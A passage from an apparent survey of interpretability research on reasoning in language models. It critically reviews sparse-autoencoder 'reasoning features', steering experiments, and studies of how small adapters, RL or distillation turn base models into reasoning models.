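Interference can also happen during training. Let L_B be the model's loss on task B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the weights. A small training step of size η that improves task A changes the loss on task B by about

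ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the two tasks depend on different weights, the product is zero and task B is unaffected. If both depend on one weight, with a gradient of 2 for task A and −3 for task B, the step raises the loss on task B by 6η, so learning A makes the model worse at B. If the gradients are 2 and 3, the step lowers the loss on B by 6η, so sharing the weight helps.

Interference should therefore favour separate neurons for tasks that need conflicting changes, and shared neurons for tasks that benefit from the same changes. This fits the overlap between mathematics and code, but the explanation is flexible enough to fit many other patterns too. Han and colleagues studied only finished models. A stronger test would measure whether the gradients of two tasks conflict early in training, and whether the tasks with the most conflict end up sharing the fewest neurons.

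The training text could also explain the resemblance to the brain. People tend to write about algebra, falling objects and hurt feelings in different places and with different words. These differences could lead a model to use separate neurons for each subject, even if sharing neurons would not have caused the computations to interfere with each other.

Researchers can also build the separation into a model. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) divided the layers of an existing model into four expert modules based on brain networks, and trained each to specialise. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer. Explicit modules evidently don't have to make a model worse at reasoning, but comparing this model with one forced by training to share its neurons would better test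 whether separation improves reasoning.

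## Sparse features said to carry reasoning, and the attempt to falsify them

Han and colleagues measured how a model chooses between two short answers. Several groups have looked for sparse features behind the doubting, rechecking and changes of method in a long chain of thought. The main difficulty is that this behaviour usually appears with a small set of cue words, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", so a feature that only tracks these words can easily be mistaken for one that takes part in the reasoning.

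### Features that are active around cue words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that sparse features carry reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19. About 85 features were active at a time, and the SAE's reconstruction accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the model's activations.

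To find cue words, the researchers compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that R1 used much more often. They dropped words that are also common in books, then picked ten that fit linguists' accounts of how people talk while exploring an idea. They scored every feature with a formula they call ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share near cue words) × H^α − (share elsewhere)

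The first share is the feature's average activation near the cue words (from two tokens before a cue word to three tokens after it), divided by the sum of all features' averages there. The second share is the same quantity for all other tokens. H is the entropy of the feature's activation across the ten words, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers set α to 0.7.

Suppose a feature has a share of 0.2% near cue words and 0.05% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.15%. If it responds equally to two of them, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.04%. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.05%. The entropy factor therefore removes detectors of a single word, but a feature that detects all ten words and has nothing to do with reasoning would score very high.

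Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features and read text that activated each one. They judged that 46 of them matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. As a check, they steered each of the 46 up and down and used GPT-4o to describe the changes in the model's writing. Based on these descriptions, most of the features fell into groups such as self-correction and numerical checking, and five fell into a mixed "other" group.

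### Better scores and longer traces

The researchers then tested whether amplifying these features improves the model's answers, using the same steering formula as Ma and colleagues, with γ = 2. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning, on three benchmarks, taking the most common of four answers to each question. They report results for seven of these ten features, five of which are in the table.

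| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 46691 (reflection) | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 (shorter traces) | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

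The paper's headline gains are 13.4 points on AIME, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA Diamond, but no single feature produced all three. Reasoning traces also grew by up to 18.5% on AIME, 20.5% on MATH-500 and 13.9% on GPQA Diamond.

These gains amount to only a few problems on each benchmark. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so 13.4 points is four problems. Four points on GPQA Diamond is eight questions out of 198. The MATH-500 gain is 11 problems out of 500, and the researchers had used the same benchmark to choose the features. They did not use AIME or GPQA for that choice, and six of the seven features improved both scores, which is better evidence. But they compared every feature with the same unsteered run, so if that run scored low by chance, all the features would look good.

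Steering a random feature equally strongly would also be a useful control. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that adding random noise to this model's activations made it write "wait" more often, apparently without making the text incoherent. Some of the longer traces could therefore be a response to any disturbance.

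However, the model solved the most AIME problems when feature 61104 was amplified, which made its traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks. If that gain is real, longer traces can't explain it.

### Do base models lack these features?

If the features are specific to reasoning, they might be missing from Llama 3.1 8B, the model DeepSeek started from. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on that model with ordinary text, then trained the SAE further after changing the model, the text or both. They counted a feature as present if the resulting SAE had one with a fairly close output direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

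| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning model | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning model | Reasoning | 51% or 60% |

The last row has two figures because the researchers reached that stage in two ways, by changing the model first or the text first. They conclude that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training.

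The third row shows why that conclusion needs care. The researchers found these 46 directions in the reasoning model, yet an SAE trained on the same model with ordinary text contained none of them, so a feature's absence from an SAE doesn't show that the model lacks it. The comparison between the second row and the last is stronger because both use reasoning text. But even with the reasoning model and reasoning text, the method missed at least 40% of the features, which the researchers attribute partly to adjusting an existing SAE instead of training a new one.

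Ward and colleagues compared the same pair of models more directly. They recorded layer 10 activations while each model read the same reasoning traces, averaged those from 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks, and subtracted the overall average to get one direction for each model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which would pass Galichin and colleagues' threshold. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

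The base model thus already represents something that the reasoning model uses to start backtracking. The direction doesn't seem to represent a cue word, since it does not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". It may not represent backtracking either, because it is active in much text where no backtracking follows. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. However, they tested only one reasoning model and measured most steering effects by counting words like "wait".

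### Features of whole steps

A single token may be too small a unit for something like reflection, which usually takes at least a sentence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, therefore trained an SAE with 2,048 features on one activation per reasoning step, without labels. They split the solutions of a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model at line breaks and recorded the activation at the end of each step.

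GPT-5 then labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or neither. The features most active on reflection had similar output directions, and the researchers averaged those specific to reflection into a single vector w of length 1. At the end of every step, they changed the activation h to

h′ = h + α (w · h) w

With α = −1, this removes the part of h that lies along w. With α = 1, it doubles that part. These are the average numbers of reflection steps on problems from AIME 2025:

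| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The number of reflection steps rises steadily with α, which is good evidence that the direction affects how often the model reflects. The same direction also worked on science and logic questions, although the SAE had been trained only on mathematics. But 81% of the reflection steps remained when the researchers removed the direction completely, so most reflection doesn't depend on it.

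Zhang and colleagues applied the vector after the last layer, where the model only has to score the next token. The vector's direct effect is therefore limited to the first word of the next step, and any later effect arises because the model continues from that word. A vector that only made "wait" more likely could produce the same table of results.

A second vector fits this reading. The researchers chose features that made the model more certain about its next token, and steering with them made "wait" and "alternatively" rarer at the start of steps. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8, but the model still solved six of 30 problems, down from seven. Most of its reflection seems to have been unnecessary, at least for the few problems this small model can solve.

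In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed features to capture only what each reasoning step adds. Their encoder and decoder both receive the earlier steps, so the sparse features don't need to store information from those steps. A simple classifier used the features to predict whether a step was correct. On grade-school mathematics, its accuracy was 78.6% or 80.6%, depending on the model, compared with 74.4% for the better of two versions using token-level features and 70.5% for a naive baseline. On the harder MATH-500, token-level features did slightly better, with 86.9% compared with 82.7% and 86.2% for the step-level features.

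The step-level features had a much larger advantage on superficial properties. On the grade-school problems, they cut the error in predicting a step's length from 25.8 to about 2, and they were far better at predicting its first word, so using a larger unit doesn't by itself filter out wording. The classifier also combines many features, so its success doesn't show that any one of them represents correctness.

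### Three criteria and a theorem

Ma and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by trying to refute the claim that a feature represents reasoning. They call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it isn't active on other text just because the text contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
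- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect cue words among an SAE's features. In their simplified model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

h = a v + b g

The vector v is the fixed direction of a cue word. The vector g contains everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the way the argument divides into steps. It is random, spread evenly over n other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The SAE has one feature for each direction, so it could rebuild h perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

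With a penalty of λ, the best solution moves every feature's activation towards zero by λ/2 and switches off any feature whose activation was smaller than that. If λ = 0.5 and a = b = 1, the cutoff is 0.25, and the cue word's activation falls from 1 to 0.75, however large n is. But the varied part's strength is spread across n directions, each with a typical size of 1/√n. With 16 directions, the typical size is 0.25, and about five directions exceed the cutoff at any one time. With 144 directions, the typical size is 0.083, and about two-thirds of the time none do.

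The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives. If its "energy" is the sum of its squared activations, the expected energy that the SAE recovers is at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b) and φ(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π)

| Directions | u | Upper bound | Exact value | Cue word's energy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 56% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 56% |

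The exact values, given by a formula in the proof, are even lower than the bound. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. If such an SAE keeps ten features and the variation covers 1,000 directions, it recovers at most about 17% of the energy.

The theorem gives a plausible reason for SAEs to favour cue words, but v doesn't have to represent a word. It could be any direction that stays the same across pieces of reasoning, including an abstract signal that the model is checking its work, and the SAE would keep that signal just as well. A feature that met the third criterion would have to be a constant direction of this kind, so the theorem can't show that genuine reasoning features don't exist.

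The result also assumes that the variation is spread evenly over many directions. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that only a few directions of reasoning behaviours are active at any moment, and they prove nearly the opposite, that an SAE recovers the true directions. Both theorems can be correct. Finding out which one applies to language models takes experiments on how the models represent reasoning.

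### What a few inserted words can do

Ma and colleagues ran their tests in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. The 14 main configurations cover two Gemma 3 models and the R1 distilled model, for which they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE. In nearly every configuration, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from web text, usually by Cohen's d, and inserted the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text.

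In the main configurations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least a small amount (d of 0.2 or more). Including the remaining eight configurations widens the range to 43% to 96%. In Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the figures were 77% with mathematical reasoning and 59% with general questions.

The range is less striking if we count only large effects (d of at least 0.8). Between 23% and 66% of features in the main configurations had effects that large, but in two Gemma 2 models only 8% or fewer did. Many features in those two models react to the inserted words without being simple word detectors.

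Means can also exaggerate the effect. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the features' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after a few words were inserted and 558 on real reasoning, so the insertions seem to close almost all of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the insertions closed only about a third of it.

Another result is harder to reconcile with general reasoning features. For each layer of the Gemma 3 models, the researchers compared the top 100 features for difficult mathematics with the top 100 for general questions. The two lists had only 11 to 32 features in common, although a feature that tracked every kind of reasoning should have been on both.

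### The search for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the features that passed the insertion test, up to 20 per main configuration, by searching for counterexamples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature responds to and wrote the test texts and paraphrases. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 features from the other configurations also failed.

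The examples show what many of these features respond to. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a worked multiplication that splits a problem into parts. Gemini proposed that it detects words like "separately" and "individually", and wrote advice on packing china and ironing shirts that also activated it. Another feature was active when the model planned its answer in the first person. It was also active on a passage about somebody who "comprehensively" filters a water supply and "thoroughly" inspects the tanks, but not on a plain statement of how to subtract 4 stickers from 7.

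### Two steering experiments with opposite results

Ma and colleagues also steered three features, and their results look like a contradiction of Galichin and colleagues' gains.

| | Galichin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Gemma-3-12B-Instruct |
| Features chosen by | ReasonScore, reading examples, MATH-500 | Cohen's d |
| Features reported | 7 | 3 |
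| AIME 2024, unsteered | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2024, steered | 56.7% to 66.7% | 10.0% to 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, unsteered | 50.0% | 37.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, steered | 46.5% to 54.0% | 13.6% to 33.3% |

The two experiments test largely different things. One model learned from R1 to write long reasoning traces, and the other is a general chat model. Ma and colleagues also never steered the features that Galichin and colleagues had selected. Galichin and colleagues reported the best of 46 candidates, whereas Ma and colleagues took the three with the highest d without first checking whether they were useful. Both experiments used AIME sets of 30 problems, so the fall from 26.7% to 10% is a loss of five problems.

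Both groups set γ to 2, but the effect also depends on the feature's highest activation and on how much disturbance the model tolerates. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 and found that their model tolerated 1 to 3. Ma and colleagues tried only 2, which may have been too strong for Gemma. The model scored 13.6% on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%, so it probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. Steering with this feature cut the number of right answers from 75 to 27, though Ma and colleagues' plain-language summary describes the effect on benchmarks as small.

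Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) shows how much steering results can depend on the setup. The company trained SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and found features for backtracking, among others. Steering from the first token of the reasoning failed. It worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked", and in two examples only at strengths of 5 to 7. When Goodfire steered some features more strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against a feature unless the researchers have varied both the strength and the starting point.

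Raising a model's benchmark scores by steering a feature doesn't prove that the feature carries out reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that simple changes to which words a model uses, and how much it writes, can raise scores. Galichin and colleagues' results show that some features are useful for controlling a reasoning model, but not that those features do any of the reasoning.

### Are the criteria too strict?

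Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. A feature that responds both to the word "therefore" and to deduction would fail the second criterion even if the model used it to reason.

The counterexample search also required little evidence to fail a feature. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and only three of each had to work as counterexamples, so a feature could behave correctly on 94% of the texts and still fail. In practice, most features failed on a much larger share of the texts. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 115 needed no more than two, which means at least three of at most ten texts of each kind had worked.

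A sparse feature can also depend much less on cue words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. In a passage of 100 tokens, one "wait" contributes only 1% of the average, so training is less likely to produce a feature for it. They picked the best feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, fixed its cutoff, and tested it on rewritten passages. When they removed the cue words but kept the backtracking, their backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages. The best features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

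That is a large improvement on Ma and colleagues' second and third criteria, though a feature that misses a third of reworded passages would still fail their search. Results across all five kinds of reasoning were more modest. Wang and colleagues average two rates: the share of passages detected without cue words and the share correctly ignored when only the cue words remain. A feature that was never active would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of an SAE that also learned to predict the neighbouring passage scored 59.2% to 64.0%.

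These tests also measure how a model represents what it reads. The passages describe somebody changing a plan, and the model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, has had no reasoning training. The tests do not show whether the same feature matters when a model abandons its own approach to a problem. Steering or ablating the feature during a long solution could test this.

### Is a language model a fair judge?

The researchers ran every text in the counterexample search through the model and measured the feature's activation, so this part of the search doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. But they used Gemini to label which texts contain reasoning and which paraphrases preserve it, and several of its labels are debatable.

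One supposed example of text without reasoning explains the steps hikers need to take, in order, to cross a mountain pass safely. Working out the steps towards a goal is a kind of planning, which many people would call reasoning. A feature that represented such steps would correctly activate on this text, but the search would count that as an error.

The paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one original passage, the model considers how to answer a question about progress in AI and recalls which areas have had the most attention lately. Its apparent paraphrase says only that generative AI is advancing quickly. This keeps the subject but leaves out the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should become inactive there. The search would treat that as evidence against the feature as well.

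Gemini also carried out every step, from proposing the explanation to giving the final verdict. Three features reached the limit of ten rounds and were still counted as failures. Ma and colleagues describe no positive control, such as a feature with a well-established role, to show that any feature could pass. Human raters who didn't know which texts had activated the feature would make the verdicts more convincing. But a stricter judge would probably change the verdict for only some of the features, since packing china and ironing shirts are hard to defend as reasoning.

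### Where the candidates came from

The way Ma and colleagues chose their candidates limits the result more than the judge does. Before ranking the features, they discarded any with a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Imagine a perfect backtracking feature that is active whenever a model abandons an approach and never at any other time. If 5% of the 64-token pieces of reasoning text contain backtracking, the feature is active on those and silent on everything else. Its ROC-AUC is

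0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

so it would never have entered the test. To reach 0.6, it would have to be active on 20% of the pieces. Its Cohen's d would be about 0.32, while the top 100 features in the main configurations averaged between 0.68 and 1.04.

This procedure favours features that are active throughout reasoning text, and style is probably what reasoning texts share most. Features for particular operations, like the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be active too rarely to qualify. ReasonScore has a related bias because it selects features around cue words. Neither method is well suited to finding a feature that is active during one kind of inference regardless of wording.

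Ma and colleagues' evidence is therefore strong against the claim that a feature represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning text, but much weaker against the existence of narrower features. They also state that reasoning may be spread over many features, or represented in a nonlinear way that no single feature could reveal. Yang and colleagues' classifiers, which predict a step's correctness from many features at once, are compatible with that possibility. A direct test would run such a classifier on text with the same insertions and paraphrases. If it kept working where each of its features failed, the information would be in the combination of features.

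## How small a change turns a base model into a reasoning model

The features that matter for reasoning are hard to pick out in a finished model because the model can do so much else. Researchers can also compare a model before and after the training that teaches it to write long chains of thought. If a very small change to the model is enough to produce this behaviour, they can examine the whole change.

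This training takes two main forms. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to predict the text of worked solutions. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to right answers.

### An adapter with 448 activations

Ordinary finetuning can alter every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. With rank 1, the simplest case, a matrix W that turns an input x into Wx becomes

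W′ = W + b aᵀ, so W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

The vector a is an input direction, b is an output direction, and a · x is a single number. If x = (2, 1), a = (1, 1) and b = (0, 0.5), that number is 3 and the adapter adds (0, 1.5) to the usual output. The adapter can only add a multiple of b to this matrix's output, so researchers can read a · x like a neuron's activation.

However, a small change can affect far more than a single neuron, because an adapter on an MLP's gate matrix shifts the gate values of all the neurons in that layer.

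In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of R1's reasoning traces. The model could already follow instructions. They adapted three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of its 64 layers, so the adapter has 448 activations per token. Its trainable weights number less than 0.03% of the model's weights.

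| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full finetuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is a share of the improvement, not of the final score. Compared with the original model, the model with the adapter solved 8 more AIME problems and the fully finetuned model solved 11 more.

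To interpret the 448 activations, the researchers gave a language model the passages on which each was strongest. One activation responded to "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to the numbers in the names of molecules. Compared with MLP neurons from the original model, the adapter's activations more often responded to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. The activations were about as easy to interpret as the neurons, but the language model judged only 22% of them to have one clear meaning. Cammarata's estimate for neuron poles is far higher, so such figures depend heavily on the standard used for a clear meaning.

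An SAE trained on all 448 activations together was easier to interpret. It had about 2,000 working features, and the same judge found one clear meaning in 62% of them. These meanings included "Hmm", "is" in mathematical definitions, and parts of the formula for a sphere's volume. Many of these are particular words or symbols, so the features are open to the objection that Ma and colleagues raised against those chosen by ReasonScore.

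Ablation showed that the MLP parts of the adapter matter most, especially those on the gate matrices. The model still did better than the original without the attention parts, but without the MLP parts it did badly on all three benchmarks and worse than the original on one. However, the parts were trained together, so the attention parts might have done better if they had been trained alone.

Steering single components gave inconclusive results. The effect was noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to backtrack a lot. The study therefore shows that the whole adapter improves reasoning, but not that any of its readable directions does so by itself.

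### Attention or the MLPs?

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, located the change elsewhere. They argue that reasoning depends mainly on attention's output projection, the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads and writes them to the residual stream. They had four kinds of evidence:

- **Weight changes:** In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, distillation had changed this matrix at least twice as much as any other.
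- **Merging:** They copied only this matrix from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model. The score on AIME 2024 rose from two problems to six, compared with seven for the reasoning model. Copying the MLPs instead produced nonsense.
- **Freezing:** They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct while keeping most of its weights fixed. Training the output projections, along with the input and output vocabulary and the normalisation weights, raised MATH-500 from 83.6% to 89.0%. Training everything raised it to 90.6%. Without the output projections, the score fell to 75.6%.
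- **Destruction:** Zeroing the output projections in layers 5 to 30 left the model able to hold a conversation, whereas zeroing any of the MLP matrices did not.

The freezing test is the most convincing, because it shows that the model can learn much of the new behaviour without any change to its MLPs. But Shao and Wu didn't try training the MLPs with the output projections frozen, which might have worked as well. The merging result disappeared in models with 7 billion parameters or more. The destruction test concerns conversation, so it doesn't show that the output projection performs reasoning.

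In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the reverse of the merging test. They took two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and replaced their MLPs with those of the base models, keeping everything else, including the output projections. The resulting models showed little sign of reasoning. When the researchers added a sparse approximation of what training had changed in the MLPs, the models gave long answers again, and the larger model's accuracy returned nearly to its original level.

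The output projection therefore isn't where reasoning resides in general. Changing only the attention matrices can also be enough. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that small adapters trained on these matrices to imitate four RL-trained models matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. Training seems able to produce similar behaviour by changing different parts of a model. If so, we can't reliably infer where a model does its reasoning from which parts training changed.

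### Steering a base model through a solution

The most direct attempt to separate new skills from better use of old ones is by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built a "hybrid" of a base model and a reasoning model in three stages:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions and trained a very small SAE on the averages. The SAEs they selected had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature had to cover a common type of step. A language model named the types, such as "Planning Next Steps" and "Expressing Uncertainty".
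2. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and found the places where the two preferred different next tokens. For each type of step, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token.
3. To solve a new problem, they ran both models on the same text. Where the models agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. Where they disagreed, the strongest SAE feature in the reasoning model determined which vector to add to the base model, and the base model then chose the token.

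The types of step were fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE five times, 93% of its features matched between runs on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work.

How well the hybrid did depended on the reasoning model's training. These three reasoning models all started from Qwen2.5-32B, and the figures are the share of the gap between base and reasoning model that the hybrid closed:

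| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Finetuning, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

For Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, the base model scored 61.1% on MATH-500, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. Across four sizes of RL-trained models, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, although the individual results it lists average about 8%.

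Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what distillation changed. The rank-1 adapter makes such a failure more plausible, since the adapter recovered most of the gain from finetuning on R1's traces. But that finetuning used only 1,000 traces. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 samples, so they may have learned much more.

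The gap also depends on how researchers test the base model. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K, only 3.4 points below its distilled counterpart. In the current version, it scored 77.3%, almost 20 points below. Some of what the hybrid recovers may therefore be the ability to answer properly under particular test conditions.

### A few tokens and a few numbers

Akgül and colleagues measured how often RL changes a model's preferred next token. In four pairs of models, RL changed it at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The new token was nearly always among the base model's top five choices, and its average rank was about two.

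When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the RL model's at those positions, accuracy matched the RL model exactly. This was guaranteed, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the RL model's text. In a better test, they corrected tokens only where the base model's uncertainty was above a threshold. This matched the RL model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another, and substantially improved accuracy in the other two.

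A few tokens can matter this much because changing one word at the start of a step can lead to a different method, and the base model can then carry out most of that method by itself.

The number of trained weights can also be tiny. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. This raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised finetuning of 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of plain text, so they can't contain a method for solving word problems.

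Each of the thirteen numbers controls a fixed pattern of changes across many weight matrices, built from directions that are already prominent in them. A single number can therefore affect neurons throughout the model, so the thirteen numbers do not correspond to thirteen units.

Much of the 15-point gain could come from learning the expected format, since the same untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K under another study's settings. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics.

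*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) may be the clearest evidence that base models already have much of the machinery for reasoning. It reports that adding trained vectors to a model's layers, with no other change, matched full RL finetuning on standard mathematics benchmarks. Each vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain any step of a particular solution. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that a vector trained at the last layer mostly affected the first word of the answer, making words like "To" and "Step" more likely.

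### Triggering reasoning and performing it

A small change can trigger a large mechanism that already exists. In an invented example, a model first gets 40 of 100 problems wrong. When it checks its work, it fixes 80% of its mistakes, but it checks only 5% of the time, so it ends up with about 62 right answers. If training makes it check 90% of the time, it gets about 89 right, even though it is no better at checking than before. Training might have changed only one direction in the model, but that wouldn't show whether the checking itself depends on one neuron, a small set or thousands.

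Hu and colleagues found something like such a trigger in their 7-billion-parameter model. They traced "wait" and similar words to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the features that describe how training changed the MLPs. Removing these features from their approximation of the model shortened its answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

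They also examined a case where the model correctly worked out the answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The number 70 contributed almost nothing to that output, and none of the features involved seemed to check the answer or represent doubt. Training appears to have added an automatic response in this case, although the base model's own MLPs may still do some checking.

Deciding when to use a skill can also be part of reasoning. A student who knows every theorem but can't tell which one applies will prove little. If the model in the example could check only 40 of its 100 answers, it would have to recognise which were probably wrong, and that may be harder than fixing them.

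The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that support this view. Models that learned individual skills before RL training could then solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. Their remaining errors were increasingly in the individual skills, which suggests that RL had improved how the models combined those skills. Similarly, the backtracking direction that Ward, Lin and colleagues found in a base model affected backtracking only after reasoning training had given the model a way to use it.

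Venhoff and colleagues' control experiments show that the choice of step matters too. In two RL-trained pairs, the hybrid closed about 77% of the gap with the right vectors but only 20% to 28% when the type of step was chosen at random. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the larger pair and made the smaller pair's hybrid worse than its base model. A general push towards longer answers would not explain these differences.

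These experiments don't show how much computation is needed to choose each step. In the hybrid, a complete reasoning model processed every token and determined when to steer and which vector to use. In the bias-only study, no separate reasoning model controlled the steering vectors, so the base model's existing weights must have determined these choices.

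## Operations that no single unit holds

The vectors that made base models reason better were directions in the residual stream, and they didn't have to line up with any neuron or sparse feature. A model's own operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or judging whether a conclusion follows, might also depend on a direction or a pattern of effects that nobody would find by examining units one at a time.

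### Removing one feature in many contexts

If a sparse feature always pushes the model towards the same output, removing it should have much the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* on Gemma-2-2B, with three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) that each had about 65,000 features. ReLU is the classic type, TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, and Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own.

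For each context, the researchers ran the later layers twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the same reconstruction with one feature removed. The feature's effect is

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

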